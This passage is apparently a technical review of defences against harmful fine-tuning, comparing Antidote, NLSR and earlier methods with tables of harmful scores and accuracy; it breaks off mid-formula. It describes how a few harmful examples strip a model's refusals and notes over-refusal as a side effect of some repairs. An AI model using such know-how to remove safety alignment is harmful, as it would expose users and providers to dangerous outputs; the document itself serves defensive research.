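# Restoring refusals after harmful fine-tuning: Antidote, NLSR, Targeted Vaccine and other methods compared

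## How fine-tuning removes refusals, and how repair is measured

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts a finished language model to a particular job. A bank might fine-tune a model to sort complaints by topic, for example. The model's developer has usually already trained it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb instructions or malware. Researchers call this step safety alignment, and fine-tuning can undo it. The fine-tuning data may contain harmful requests paired with compliant answers, added deliberately or by accident. Training on such data is called harmful fine-tuning, and it can produce a model that does its new job well but also answers harmful requests.

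Realignment is any step after fine-tuning that tries to restore refusals, usually by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Judging such a step requires comparing three versions of the same model. The aligned model has had safety training and is the customer's starting point. The undefended model has then had ordinary fine-tuning, with no protection or repair. The repaired model is the result of realignment.

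### Fine-tuning as a service

Most work on realignment assumes that the customer has no access to the weights. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains the model and hosts the result, and the customer sends it requests over the internet. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) specify that the customer chooses the data and the provider controls everything else, including the training algorithm, its settings, and any changes to the weights between training and release.

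Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes how this works in practice. Each line of the uploaded file holds a conversation with the answer the customer wants (the sample file teaches a chatbot to answer factual questions sarcastically). A job needs at least ten examples, and Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands. Training takes minutes to hours, after which the customer deploys the model. As of March 2025, Microsoft screened the uploaded data for categories such as violence and self-harm, then simulated a conversation with the trained model to look for harmful answers before allowing deployment. OpenAI apparently runs similar checks. In a thread on its forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a dataset that had once passed OpenAI's safety tests now failed them with the same settings. Such checks can block a bad model but leave the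 customer with nothing to use, whereas realignment would let the provider ship a working model.

Huang and colleagues describe two ways harmful examples get into the file. In the more common case, the customer collected data carelessly and did not, or could not, filter it. In the other, the customer wants the model to misbehave, perhaps to embarrass the provider, whose servers would deliver the harmful answers.

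Commercial fine-tuning has changed since researchers first studied the problem. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their fine-tuned versions, will shut down on 14 January 2027. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of some of the same models on its own cloud, and its February 2026 schedule planned for GPT-4o deployments to run until 31 March 2027 (Microsoft, 2026).

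Other companies still offer fine-tuning after OpenAI's exit, much of it now on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Google Cloud lets customers tune its Gemini models on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning, where a scoring function rewards the model's good answers. It also tunes open-weight models, as Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains with Llama 3.1 as the example. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's old Claude 3 Haiku and seven sizes and versions of Meta's Llama. A March notice, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), added a dozen open-weight models on another Amazon service, including gpt-oss-120b and several from the Qwen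 family. However, someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it at home can skip the repair, because no provider stands between training and use.

### Supervised fine-tuning, LoRA and the three points of intervention

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual method in this research, means training on examples of correct answers. For each example the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) of the wanted answer, given the request and the tokens before it. Training nudges the weights so that those probabilities rise. In symbols, for a request x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it lowers the loss

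L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This formula has no term for refusals, so if a change to the weights makes the customer's answers slightly more likely but also weakens a refusal, the training algorithm will still make it.

Updating every weight is expensive, so providers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

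W′ = W + BA.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so there are 65,536 numbers to train, 0.4% as many as in W. Microsoft uses LoRA for its fine-tuning service, and Google Cloud uses it for reinforcement tuning of Gemini. LoRA also makes repair easier because BA contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so a provider can shrink it, project it or delete parts of it without changing W.

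A provider can intervene before, during or after the customer's fine-tuning. Beforehand, it can harden the aligned model so that later training does less damage. The provider does this once for all customers, but without having seen their data. Targeted Vaccine works this way, although writers often list it with repair methods. During fine-tuning, the provider can filter the uploaded data, mix in safety examples or restrict how far the weights move. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, describes intervention after fine-tuning as detecting and correcting the damage without full retraining.

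Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers usually don't repeat safety training after each fine-tuning job. Alignment datasets are typically large, so training on one again for every customer costs too much, and the extra training may reduce the performance the customer paid for. Most realignment methods are designed to avoid one or both problems.

### Why refusals disappear

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat model, on openly harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in both, the researchers wrote in a policy brief for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and the job cost $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Microsoft tells its customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's answers, which may well be true for teaching a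 new skill. The models in the 2023 experiment also helped with bomb-making and malware, which the ten examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed a general restraint on behaviour the model already had, rather than adding new bad behaviour.

In practice, harmful examples would more likely be a minority in an otherwise ordinary file. Researchers call the harmful fraction of the fine-tuning data the harmful share, or p. Huang and colleagues took Llama 2 7B without its original safety training and aligned it on 1,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 more, which mixed film-review sentences for sentiment labelling with various shares of harmful pairs. Harmful answers became more frequent as p rose, but accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, so a customer or provider who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

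Huang and colleagues also tracked the model's loss and internal representations. The loss on the original safety examples rose, meaning the model became less likely to give the refusals it had learned. The loss on harmful answers fell, even for harmful examples that were never in the fine-tuning data, so training on a few compliant answers also made the model more likely to comply with other kinds of requests. The representations of the safety examples drifted, more so for larger p. They call this drift a plausible reason for the harm because the two rise together, but this correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

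Fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove refusals. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built an aligned model from the Llama 2 7B base model using about 7,700 safety examples, and 3.33% of its answers to harmful test requests were harmful. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful request-and-answer pairs, the figure was 64.00%. A version that had never had any safety examples scored 63.33%, so the 100 pairs had removed essentially all the benefit of the safety training. Fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, raised the aligned model's figure to 29.67%, and Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and answers, raised it to 32.33%. Just 100 ordinary Alpaca requests that ask for lists raised it to 69.67%, higher than the 100 harmful pairs did.

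Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow range of examples gives a narrow safeguard, which is overwritten by fine-tuning on data that the model represents similarly to those examples. To test this, they ranked the safety examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the customer's data, then aligned separate models on the 5,000 most similar and the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 44.67% of answers were harmful with the similar set and 39.67% with the dissimilar one. The gap was smaller after fine-tuning on SAMSum, at 39.00% against 35.67%.

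For both harmless datasets, the effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is modest compared with the damage from fine-tuning. Even the model with the dissimilar safety data went from 6.67% to 39.67% on Alpaca. On the 100 harmful pairs the order reversed, and with only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse on Alpaca than the most similar one. Similarity seems to contribute to the loss, but most of it remains unexplained.

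The damage harmless data does also depends on the task and the training settings. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on sentiment labels alone hardly changed the share of harmful answers. One-word labels may leave less room to disturb how a model answers open questions. They also preferred a low learning rate (the size of each training step), partly because it limits the harm. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey with its own experiments, again found that purely benign samples can compromise safety alignment, and that how well a defence works depends on the model.

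### Scoring the answers

To measure safety, researchers send the model harmful requests that it did not see in training and score what comes back. Three measures are common:

- Harmful score: the percentage of answers that an automatic judge marks unsafe. Lower is better.
- Safety rate: the percentage of answers judged safe. Higher is better, and with the same judge and requests it equals 100 minus the harmful score.
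- Attack success rate: the percentage of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, as judged in papers that use this measure. Lower is better.

In an invented example, a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door without anyone noticing. The aligned model refuses to help with breaking into a home. A judge reads the request and answer together and marks the answer safe, so it adds nothing to the harmful score. The undefended model lists tools and steps, which the judge marks unsafe. In a test of 200 requests, each unsafe answer adds half a percentage point to the harmful score.

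Papers often calculate the attack success rate with a cruder rule. Hossain and colleagues search the answer for a refusal keyword, such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry", and count any answer without one as a successful attack. For the two answers above, both methods give the same result. But a model fine-tuned on sentiment labels might reply to the same request with the single word "negative", which is harmless but counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal keyword. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry you're locked out" and then explains how to pick the lock counts as a refusal. Such differences between the methods are one reason scores from different papers do not match.

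Hossain and colleagues also report a "harmfulness score", but theirs is an average rating, not a percentage like the one above. GPT-4o mini rates 150 answers from each of two test sets on a scale from 1 to 5.

A model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful score but be useless, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test. The usual second measure is task accuracy, the model's score on the test set of the customer's task, which many papers call fine-tuning accuracy. Huang and colleagues ask that a defence keep harmful answers few after fine-tuning and task performance the same as, or similar to, what it would be without the defence. It is therefore natural to compare a repaired model with the undefended one on both harmful score and task accuracy.

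### Test tasks and the BeaverTails data

Five tasks stand in for the customer's job in much of this research. The training sizes are those that Hossain and colleagues use.

| Task | What the model has to do | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Label a film-review sentence as positive or negative | 5,000 |
| AGNEWS | Sort a news item into one of four topics | 5,000 |
| GSM8K | Solve a school arithmetic problem that takes several steps | 5,000 |
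| SQL | Turn a question into a database query | 1,000 |
| SAMSum | Summarise a messenger conversation | 1,000 |

Researchers score SST2 and AGNEWS by checking the model's label, and GSM8K by checking its final number. Summaries have no single right answer, so researchers usually measure word overlap with a summary that a person wrote, and "accuracy" is a loose name for the result. GSM8K is a more demanding check than SST2 because a repair could damage multi-step reasoning and barely change the SST2 score.

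The harmful examples mostly come from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Hossain and colleagues mix these examples into the customer's data at a low share of 5% and a high share of 30%. Researchers also use other versions of the dataset, which pair harmful questions with safe answers, for alignment, and they often use its classifier, Beavertails-moderation, to judge the model's answers. Huang and colleagues used BeaverTails for all three purposes in the sentiment experiment.

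Taking the harmful examples for both the defence and the attack from one dataset is convenient, but it can make a defence look more effective than it is. The papers do require that the examples a provider uses to build a defence differ from those in the attack, since otherwise the test would mean little. Yet different examples from one dataset share its topics and style, so a repair that works on them may do worse on harmful requests from other sources.

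### Percentage points and relative change

Papers often report that a repair cut the harmful score by some percentage. This can mean either a drop in percentage points, which is the starting score minus the score after repair, or a relative drop, which is that difference divided by the starting score.

The difference between percentage points and relative change matters in the similarity study, whose abstract reports a reduction in harmfulness of "up to 10.33%". That figure matches an Alpaca comparison in which Hsiung and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The harmful score was 27.67% with similar alignment data and 17.33% with dissimilar data, a reduction of about 10.3 percentage points, or 37% in relative terms. A reader who took the 10.33% as relative would expect the score to fall only to about 24.8%.

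## Antidote: deleting weights linked to harmful answers

Antidote is a realignment method that sets some of a fine-tuned model's weights to zero. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) argue that particular weights produce the harmful answers, so deleting them should restore refusals however the customer fine-tuned the model. Tiansheng Huang, the lead author, also led the survey of attacks and defences described above. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, published *Antidote* in July 2025. The detailed results here come from the 2024 preprint, and some figures in the conference version may differ.

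### Earlier defences under high learning rates and many epochs

The motive for Antidote was a weakness in earlier defences. Some tasks need a high learning rate, or many epochs (passes through the training data), before the model learns them well. Huang and colleagues tested whether four defences still worked under such settings. Vaccine and RepNoise harden the model before the customer's fine-tuning, while Lisa and LDIFS restrain it during fine-tuning:

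- Vaccine trains the model to keep giving safe answers while its internal representations are disturbed.
- RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful examples towards random noise, which should make harmful answers harder to learn.
- Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, and penalises large moves of the weights between the two.
- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal representations of the customer's data, compared with those of the aligned model.

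The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a school arithmetic task, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. Each cell below gives the harmful score, with task accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. The last column shows Antidote's results under the same conditions.

| Learning rate | Undefended | Vaccine | RepNoise | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 (4.3) | 46.5 (1.8) | 52.5 (4.8) | 52.3 (4.0) | 53.2 (4.0) | 53.5 (4.1) |
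| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 (14.0) | 66.0 (10.9) | 70.1 (12.6) | 55.0 (5.7) | 56.1 (4.8) | 61.8 (11.2) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 (23.1) | 79.4 (25.5) | 79.0 (24.9) | 64.4 (13.6) | 59.0 (5.4) | 65.6 (17.5) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 (21.9) | 80.6 (24.2) | 80.2 (23.5) | 73.2 (21.9) | 68.5 (6.1) | 65.3 (16.1) |
| 10⁻³ | 79.8 (23.3) | 77.5 (25.8) | 75.5 (24.7) | 77.3 (24.7) | 78.5 (14.1) | 68.8 (20.4) |

At the highest learning rate, all four earlier defences came within five points of the undefended model's harmful score. Increasing training from one epoch to 40 also raised the score from 55.4 to 75.0 with Lisa and from 56.7 to 72.4 with LDIFS. Huang and colleagues explain that larger or more numerous training steps can undo the hardening that Vaccine and RepNoise provide. With Lisa and LDIFS, the same steps move the model too far from its aligned state, despite the penalties meant to keep it close.

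This explanation fits Lisa and LDIFS better than Vaccine and RepNoise, which failed under ordinary settings as well as extreme ones. Vaccine and RepNoise gave almost no protection at any learning rate where the model learned the task properly. At 10⁻⁵, for example, Vaccine's harmful score was 79.4, against 80.1 with no defence. Neither method's harmful score was more than a point below the undefended model's at any number of epochs, including one.

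Customers also probably don't need the most extreme settings. The undefended model solved 23.1% of the arithmetic problems at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 23.3% at 10⁻³. Five epochs of training gave 25.8%, slightly more than 40 did. With Lisa, however, accuracy was 13.6% at 10⁻⁵ and 24.7% at 10⁻³. Lisa slows the customer's training, and a provider who raises the learning rate to compensate loses most of the protection.

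### Scoring and deleting the weights

To use Antidote, a provider needs a collection of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which Huang and colleagues call the realignment dataset. They use 2,000 pairs by default. After the customer's fine-tuning, the provider runs these pairs through the model and records the inputs that each weight receives. It then calculates a Wanda score for every weight, using a formula that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023 for compressing language models:

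score of weight j = average over the examples of |wⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂.

Here |wⱼ| is the absolute value of the weight, and Xⱼ is the list of values that the weight multiplies as the model reads one example. The norm ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of those values. If an input is 2.4 on one token and 3.2 on the next, its norm over the two is 4. The formula includes the input because a weight affects the output only through the product of the two, so even a large weight has little effect if its input is nearly always close to zero.

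The provider ranks the weights by score, selects the top fraction α (the mask ratio), and sets those weights to zero. In symbols,

w̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ ŵ,

where ŵ holds the fine-tuned weights, m has a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Researchers call this kind of deletion pruning.

Take an invented model with four weights and a mask ratio of 0.25, so that the provider deletes one of them:

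| Weight | Input norm on harmful examples | Wanda score | Weight after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.0 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Antidote deletes the weight of 0.6, although −2 is larger in magnitude and 0.1 has a much stronger input. A rule based only on magnitude would have deleted −2.

Compression removes the weights with the lowest Wanda scores, because the model can do without them. Antidote instead removes the weights with the highest scores on harmful examples, on the assumption that they are responsible for harmful answers. But these weights may matter just as much for a recipe or a news report, and the formula includes no comparison with harmless text.

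The procedure takes very little compute because it involves no training. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, it took 0.04 hours, or about two and a half minutes, compared with 0.78 hours for the fine-tuning before it. It used 22 GB of memory, against 33 GB for the fine-tuning. Vaccine added 0.92 hours to the safety training, which a provider would do only once, whereas Antidote has to run for every customer, but it lengthens each job by only about 5%.

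### Results on different tasks and models

In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Both stages used rank-256 LoRA. They tested each model on 1,000 unseen harmful requests. The test requests, the judge, and the harmful examples in the customer's data and the realignment dataset all came from BeaverTails.

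| Task | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, Antidote | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 79.4 | 64.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| AGNEWS | 79.6 | 69.5 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.8 | 65.3 | 21.9 | 16.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 73.8 | 60.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 |

AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions. Its "accuracy" is how often ChatGPT prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

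On SST2 the harmful score fell by 14.8 percentage points, a 19% reduction that left nearly two-thirds of the answers unsafe. The accuracy loss was small on SST2 and AlpacaEval but larger on the other two tasks. On GSM8K accuracy fell by 5.8 points, more than a quarter of its previous value, even though Antidote used a lower mask ratio of 0.05 for that task.

The preprint's text reports a smaller accuracy loss from Antidote than its table shows. Across the five learning rates tested on GSM8K, the text puts the average loss at 0.38 points, but the table's averages are 17.3% for the undefended model and 13.9% for Antidote, a loss of about 3.5 points. The text also understates some of the safety gains. It gives an average reduction in harmful score of 6.56 points over the same five rates, while the table implies 9.2.

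The repaired models may still score so badly partly because the aligned model was weakly aligned to begin with. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, fine-tuning barely taught the model any arithmetic, yet its harmful score was 52.8, so the aligned model probably gave unsafe answers to about half the test requests before fine-tuning. The aligned Llama 2 7B that Hsiung and colleagues built scored 3.33% on their own test. If the starting level here was about 53, harmful fine-tuning on SST2 added about 27 points and Antidote removed 15 of them. This reading is more favourable to Antidote, but it leaves open how the method would do on a model that refused reliably before fine-tuning.

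On SST2, Antidote lowered the harmful score by about the same amount whether 5% or 50% of the customer's data was harmful, from 76.7 to 61.2 at 5% and from 80.2 to 64.5 at 50%. Lisa did slightly better at 5%, with a score of 60.9, but worse at 50%, with 72.1. Antidote did not help when the data contained nothing harmful. The score was 52.9 with it and 52.3 without it, and accuracy dropped by 2.3 points. A provider that cannot tell which files contain harmful examples would therefore also reduce accuracy for customers whose data is harmless.

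The size of the customer's dataset affected the undefended model more than the repaired one. Antidote reduced the harmful score from 65.5 to 57.0 with 100 SST2 examples, and from 80.7 to 61.7 with 3,000. Lisa reached a lower score of 52.8 with 100 examples, but its accuracy was only 26.7% on a task with two possible labels, so it had not learned the task.

Huang and colleagues describe Antidote as agnostic to the training settings because the procedure needs no information about them, but its results still vary somewhat with those settings. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, its harmful score on GSM8K was 68.8, up from 65.6 at 10⁻⁵ but still 6.7 points below RepNoise, the next best method at that rate. The score did not trend upward with more epochs and was 63.6 after 40, but accuracy was then 13.9%, compared with 24.6% for the undefended model.

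The advantage over Lisa also comes mostly from the high learning rates. Averaged over all five learning rates, Antidote had a harmful score of 63.0 and an accuracy of 13.9%, compared with 64.4 and 14.0% for Lisa. The comparison includes no other method that repairs the model after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods, including Safe LoRA, may be equally insensitive to the training settings. This robustness may simply come from acting after training, whatever the method.

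Antidote also lowered the harmful scores of two other models fine-tuned on SST2, Mistral 7B from 80.3 to 64.8 and Google's Gemma 7B from 80.9 to 59.4. Their accuracy fell by 1.0 and 2.2 points, respectively. The researchers suggest that the method works better on stronger models, because Gemma was the strongest of the three and improved most. But Mistral improved by only 0.7 points more than Llama 2, so the evidence for this comes largely from Gemma.

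In one example, the models were asked what to steal from the defence company General Dynamics. The undefended model recommended confidential documents about military contracts. The model repaired with Antidote answered "Nothing" and explained that the company's products are sensitive and classified. The BeaverTails classifier marked this answer harmless, and the preprint presents it as a refusal. But it contains none of the usual refusal phrases, so a keyword check would probably count it as a successful attack.

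### Combining Antidote with Vaccine and Lisa

Since Antidote acts last, a provider can add it to defences from earlier stages. Huang and colleagues tried three such combinations on SST2 and averaged the results over fine-tuning sets containing 10%, 20% and 50% harmful data.

| Method | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote alone | 63.4 | 92.7 |
| Vaccine, then Antidote | 61.0 | 92.9 |
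| Lisa, then Antidote | 61.2 | 92.0 |
| Vaccine and Lisa, then Antidote | 62.7 | 92.7 |

Vaccine followed by Antidote did best, surprisingly, since Vaccine alone had not lowered the harmful score in the same SST2 tests with harmful data. The preprint jokingly recommends using all three together, but that combination gained the least. With 1,000 test requests, a single score can vary by about three points in either direction depending on which requests happen to be chosen. Averaging over three shares of harmful data reduces that error, but differences of one or two points are still weak evidence for preferring one combination.

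### The choice of mask ratio

The mask ratio α controls how much of the model Antidote deletes. On SST2, higher values made the model safer but less accurate:

| Mask ratio α | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.6 | 95.0 |
| 0.05 | 68.7 | 94.5 |
| 0.10 | 64.6 | 93.4 |
| 0.15 | 58.9 | 91.1 |
| 0.25 | 57.0 | 80.1 |

Raising the ratio from 0.10 to 0.15 looks like a reasonable tradeoff, since it lowered the harmful score by 5.7 points and accuracy by 2.3. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered accuracy by another 11 points and the harmful score by less than two. The best ratio probably differs between tasks. SST2 requires only a one-word answer, while on GSM8K the model had already lost over a quarter of its correct answers at what the preprint gives as a ratio of 0.05.

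The preprint is inconsistent about which ratio produced its main result. It gives the default as 0.2, but its main figures for SST2, a harmful score of 64.6 and an accuracy of 93.35%, match those in the row for 0.1. The harmful score had already fallen to 58.9 at 0.15, so 0.2 would be unlikely to give 64.6. Repeating the experiment with the stated default would probably produce a safer and less accurate model than the one in the main results. The public code may not resolve this, because git-disl, the researchers' lab on GitHub, describes it as an "unofficial re-implementation".

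A ratio of 0.1, applied to all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, would delete about 700 million of them, though the plain-language summary of *Antidote* for ICML describes identifying "a few harmful parameters" and zeroing them out.

### Whether the deleted weights are specific to harm

If Antidote finds weights responsible for harmful answers, using harmful examples to choose which weights to delete should work much better than using harmless ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues calculated Wanda scores on the realignment dataset, on the customer's full fine-tuning data, and on that data without its harmful examples, then deleted the highest-scoring weights in each case.

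| Data used to choose the weights | Harmful score at p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 63.1 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Customer's full data | 63.3 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| Customer's harmless data only | 63.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 68.5 |

Choosing weights with the harmful examples gave the lowest average, but it was only 1.1 points lower than with the harmless data. The undefended model averaged 78.8 over the same four harmful shares in the main SST2 results, so deleting weights chosen with harmless data achieved about 90% of the reduction achieved with harmful examples. The researchers conclude from this table that the realignment dataset is necessary. A more natural reading is that it helps slightly, since the harmful examples beat the harmless ones at all four shares, but never by more than two points.

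A related test varied the number of harmful examples. With none, the Wanda score reduces to the size of the weight, so Antidote deletes the largest weights. This lowered the harmful score from 79.4 for the undefended model to 72.1. Five harmful examples lowered it to 70.6 and 1,000 to 69.3, after which more examples made no difference. Deleting the largest weights therefore accounted for roughly seven of the ten points by which Antidote lowered the score.

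Both tests apparently used a mask ratio of 0.05, since their scores at a 20% harmful share are close to the 68.7 that this ratio gave elsewhere. A higher ratio might separate the datasets more clearly. Both tests also give harmful scores but no task accuracy. Using the customer's own data to choose which weights to delete could well remove the ones the customer's task needs most. If so, the harmful examples may be useful mainly because choosing weights with them does less damage to task accuracy.

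Still, much of the benefit seems to come from disturbing the fine-tuned model in a fairly general way. The later method *Panacea* starts from a similar observation, that adding random noise to the weights also reduces harmful answers, although it damages task performance. Harmful fine-tuning may create a tendency to comply that is easier to disrupt than the older tendency to refuse, so many kinds of damage would restore some refusals. That would explain why the choice of data matters so little, but none of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

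Huang and colleagues also support their account by measuring harmful embedding drift, the change in the model's representations of the safety examples. This drift grew with the learning rate and the number of epochs for the other defences but stayed small for Antidote. Before pruning, the Antidote model is identical to the undefended one and has the same drift, so deleting the weights must have moved its representations back towards those of the aligned model.

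This is good evidence that pruning reverses part of what fine-tuning did to the model, but weaker evidence that the deleted weights were specifically harmful. The Antidote paper compares the drift with that of other defences, not with that of models pruned using harmless data or weight size alone. Those models had nearly the same harmful scores and might show nearly the same drift.

Weights specific to harmful answers may nonetheless exist. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning a selected set of weights in several models sharply reduced harmful answers to a range of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and largely preserved general ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights or random weights of matching size did not reproduce the effect. Antidote's tests showed no such contrast, since deleting weights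 by size alone gave most of the benefit. However, the 2026 paper's pruned models tended to over-refuse, and they turned down more harmless requests for financial advice.

Refusals also seem to depend on particular parts of the model. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei et al. (2024) found regions whose removal made models unsafe without much affecting their usefulness. A pruning rule that ranks weights only by their activity on harmful requests could therefore delete weights that support refusals, because an aligned model has to process a harmful request to refuse it.

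## NLSR: copying safety neurons from a reference model

Neuron-Level Safety Realignment (NLSR) replaces some of a fine-tuned model's weights with values from a safer model, whereas Antidote sets weights to zero. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. A 2024 preprint has an appendix with further experiments.

The provider first builds the safer model, called the reference model, and finds the positions in it that seem to matter most for safety. It does this once. After each customer's fine-tuning, it looks for layers where the values at those positions have changed a lot. In some of those layers, it replaces the changed values with the reference model's.

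In NLSR, a "neuron" is a single number in one of the two LoRA matrices, B or A, much as Wei et al. use the word for a single weight. The term is a little misleading, because it usually means a unit of the network whose activity depends on many weights. Yi and colleagues use LoRA with a rank of 128. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, B and A together then hold about 1.05 million numbers, and NLSR treats a fifth of them, about 210,000, as safety-critical neurons.

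### Building the reference model by extrapolation

The reference model comes from two other models. To make the first, the provider trains a base model on 2,000 questions with harmless answers from BeaverTails, which gives the LoRA weights W₀. To make the second, it continues training with preference optimisation on 2,000 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, which teaches the model to favour the harmless answer in each pair over the harmful one. This gives the weights Wₐ. Customers fine-tune this second model, called the aligned model.

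To get the reference weights Wₑ, the provider continues in the direction that preference optimisation took:

Wₑ = (1 + β)Wₐ − βW₀.

This is the same as adding β(Wₐ − W₀) to Wₐ. Suppose one weight is 0.20 in W₀ and 0.30 in Wₐ. With β = 0.9, the paper's default, the reference value is 1.9 × 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.39. Preference optimisation moved the weight by 0.10, and extrapolation moves it another 0.09 with no further training.

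Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this formula in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* to make models follow instructions better. They assume that the aligned model, Wₐ, lies partway along a straight line from W₀ to a better-aligned model, and they solve for that better-aligned model. If alignment improved all the way from W₀ to Wₐ and has not yet peaked, a small step further along the line should improve it again. The argument uses a first-order approximation, so it only covers small steps.

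For twelve public models, Zheng and colleagues chose β from values between 0.1 and 0.5. NLSR's β of 0.9 is well above that range, but its training is different, so the values may not be comparable. Zheng and colleagues also warn that extrapolation amplifies anything else the model learned in training, such as a bias towards long answers. In safety training, the obvious side effect would be over-refusal.

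Yi and colleagues tried values of β up to 0.9. At 0.9, the reference model refused nearly all the harmful test requests, and its scores on four short tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Those tests contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they would not reveal over-refusal.

### Finding the safety-critical positions

To find the positions, the provider runs harmful requests with safe answers through the model and records what each layer produces. If W is a layer's weight matrix and X holds its inputs, the outputs are WX. A singular value decomposition of WX finds the directions that account for most of the output, in order of importance. NLSR keeps the top fifth of them as the columns of a matrix U and projects the weights onto them:

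Ŵ = UUᵀW.

Ŵ reproduces the layer's outputs on the safety examples more closely than any other matrix with that limited rank. Wei et al. introduced this step as ActSVD. NLSR then ranks the entries in each row of Ŵ by absolute value and marks the top 20% as safety-critical.

In an invented example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and NLSR keeps a single direction, (0.8, 0.6).

| Position | Value in W | Value in Ŵ |
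|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Row 2, column 2 | −0.8 | 0 |

If NLSR marked one position per row, it would choose column 1 in both rows, even though −0.8 is much larger in magnitude than 0.1. Column 2 pushes the output at a right angle to the dominant direction of the safe answers, so NLSR would not select it.

Wei et al. found that weights ranked highly for safety are often important for other tasks too. When they removed the top-ranked weights from Llama 2 7B Chat, its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They therefore excluded weights that also ranked highly on ordinary instructions. NLSR has no such step, but it may need it less because it replaces weights instead of removing them.

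### Choosing layers and copying the values

For each layer, NLSR compares the marked entries in the reference model with those in the customer's model, using cosine similarity:

S = ⟨W′ₑ, W′ₜ⟩ / (‖W′ₑ‖ ‖W′ₜ‖).

W′ₑ and W′ₜ are the layer's LoRA updates in the reference model and the customer's model, calculated from the marked entries alone. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the updates' overall sizes. If the reference values are (3, 4) and the customer's are (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the customer's are (4, −3), it is 0. Because the measure ignores size, (1.5, 2) would score 1, the maximum, against (3, 4), and a layer whose safety entries had all shrunk by half would look undamaged.

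NLSR ranks the layers by similarity and makes a random draw for each one. The probability of leaving a layer alone is

P = P_L + δr/N,

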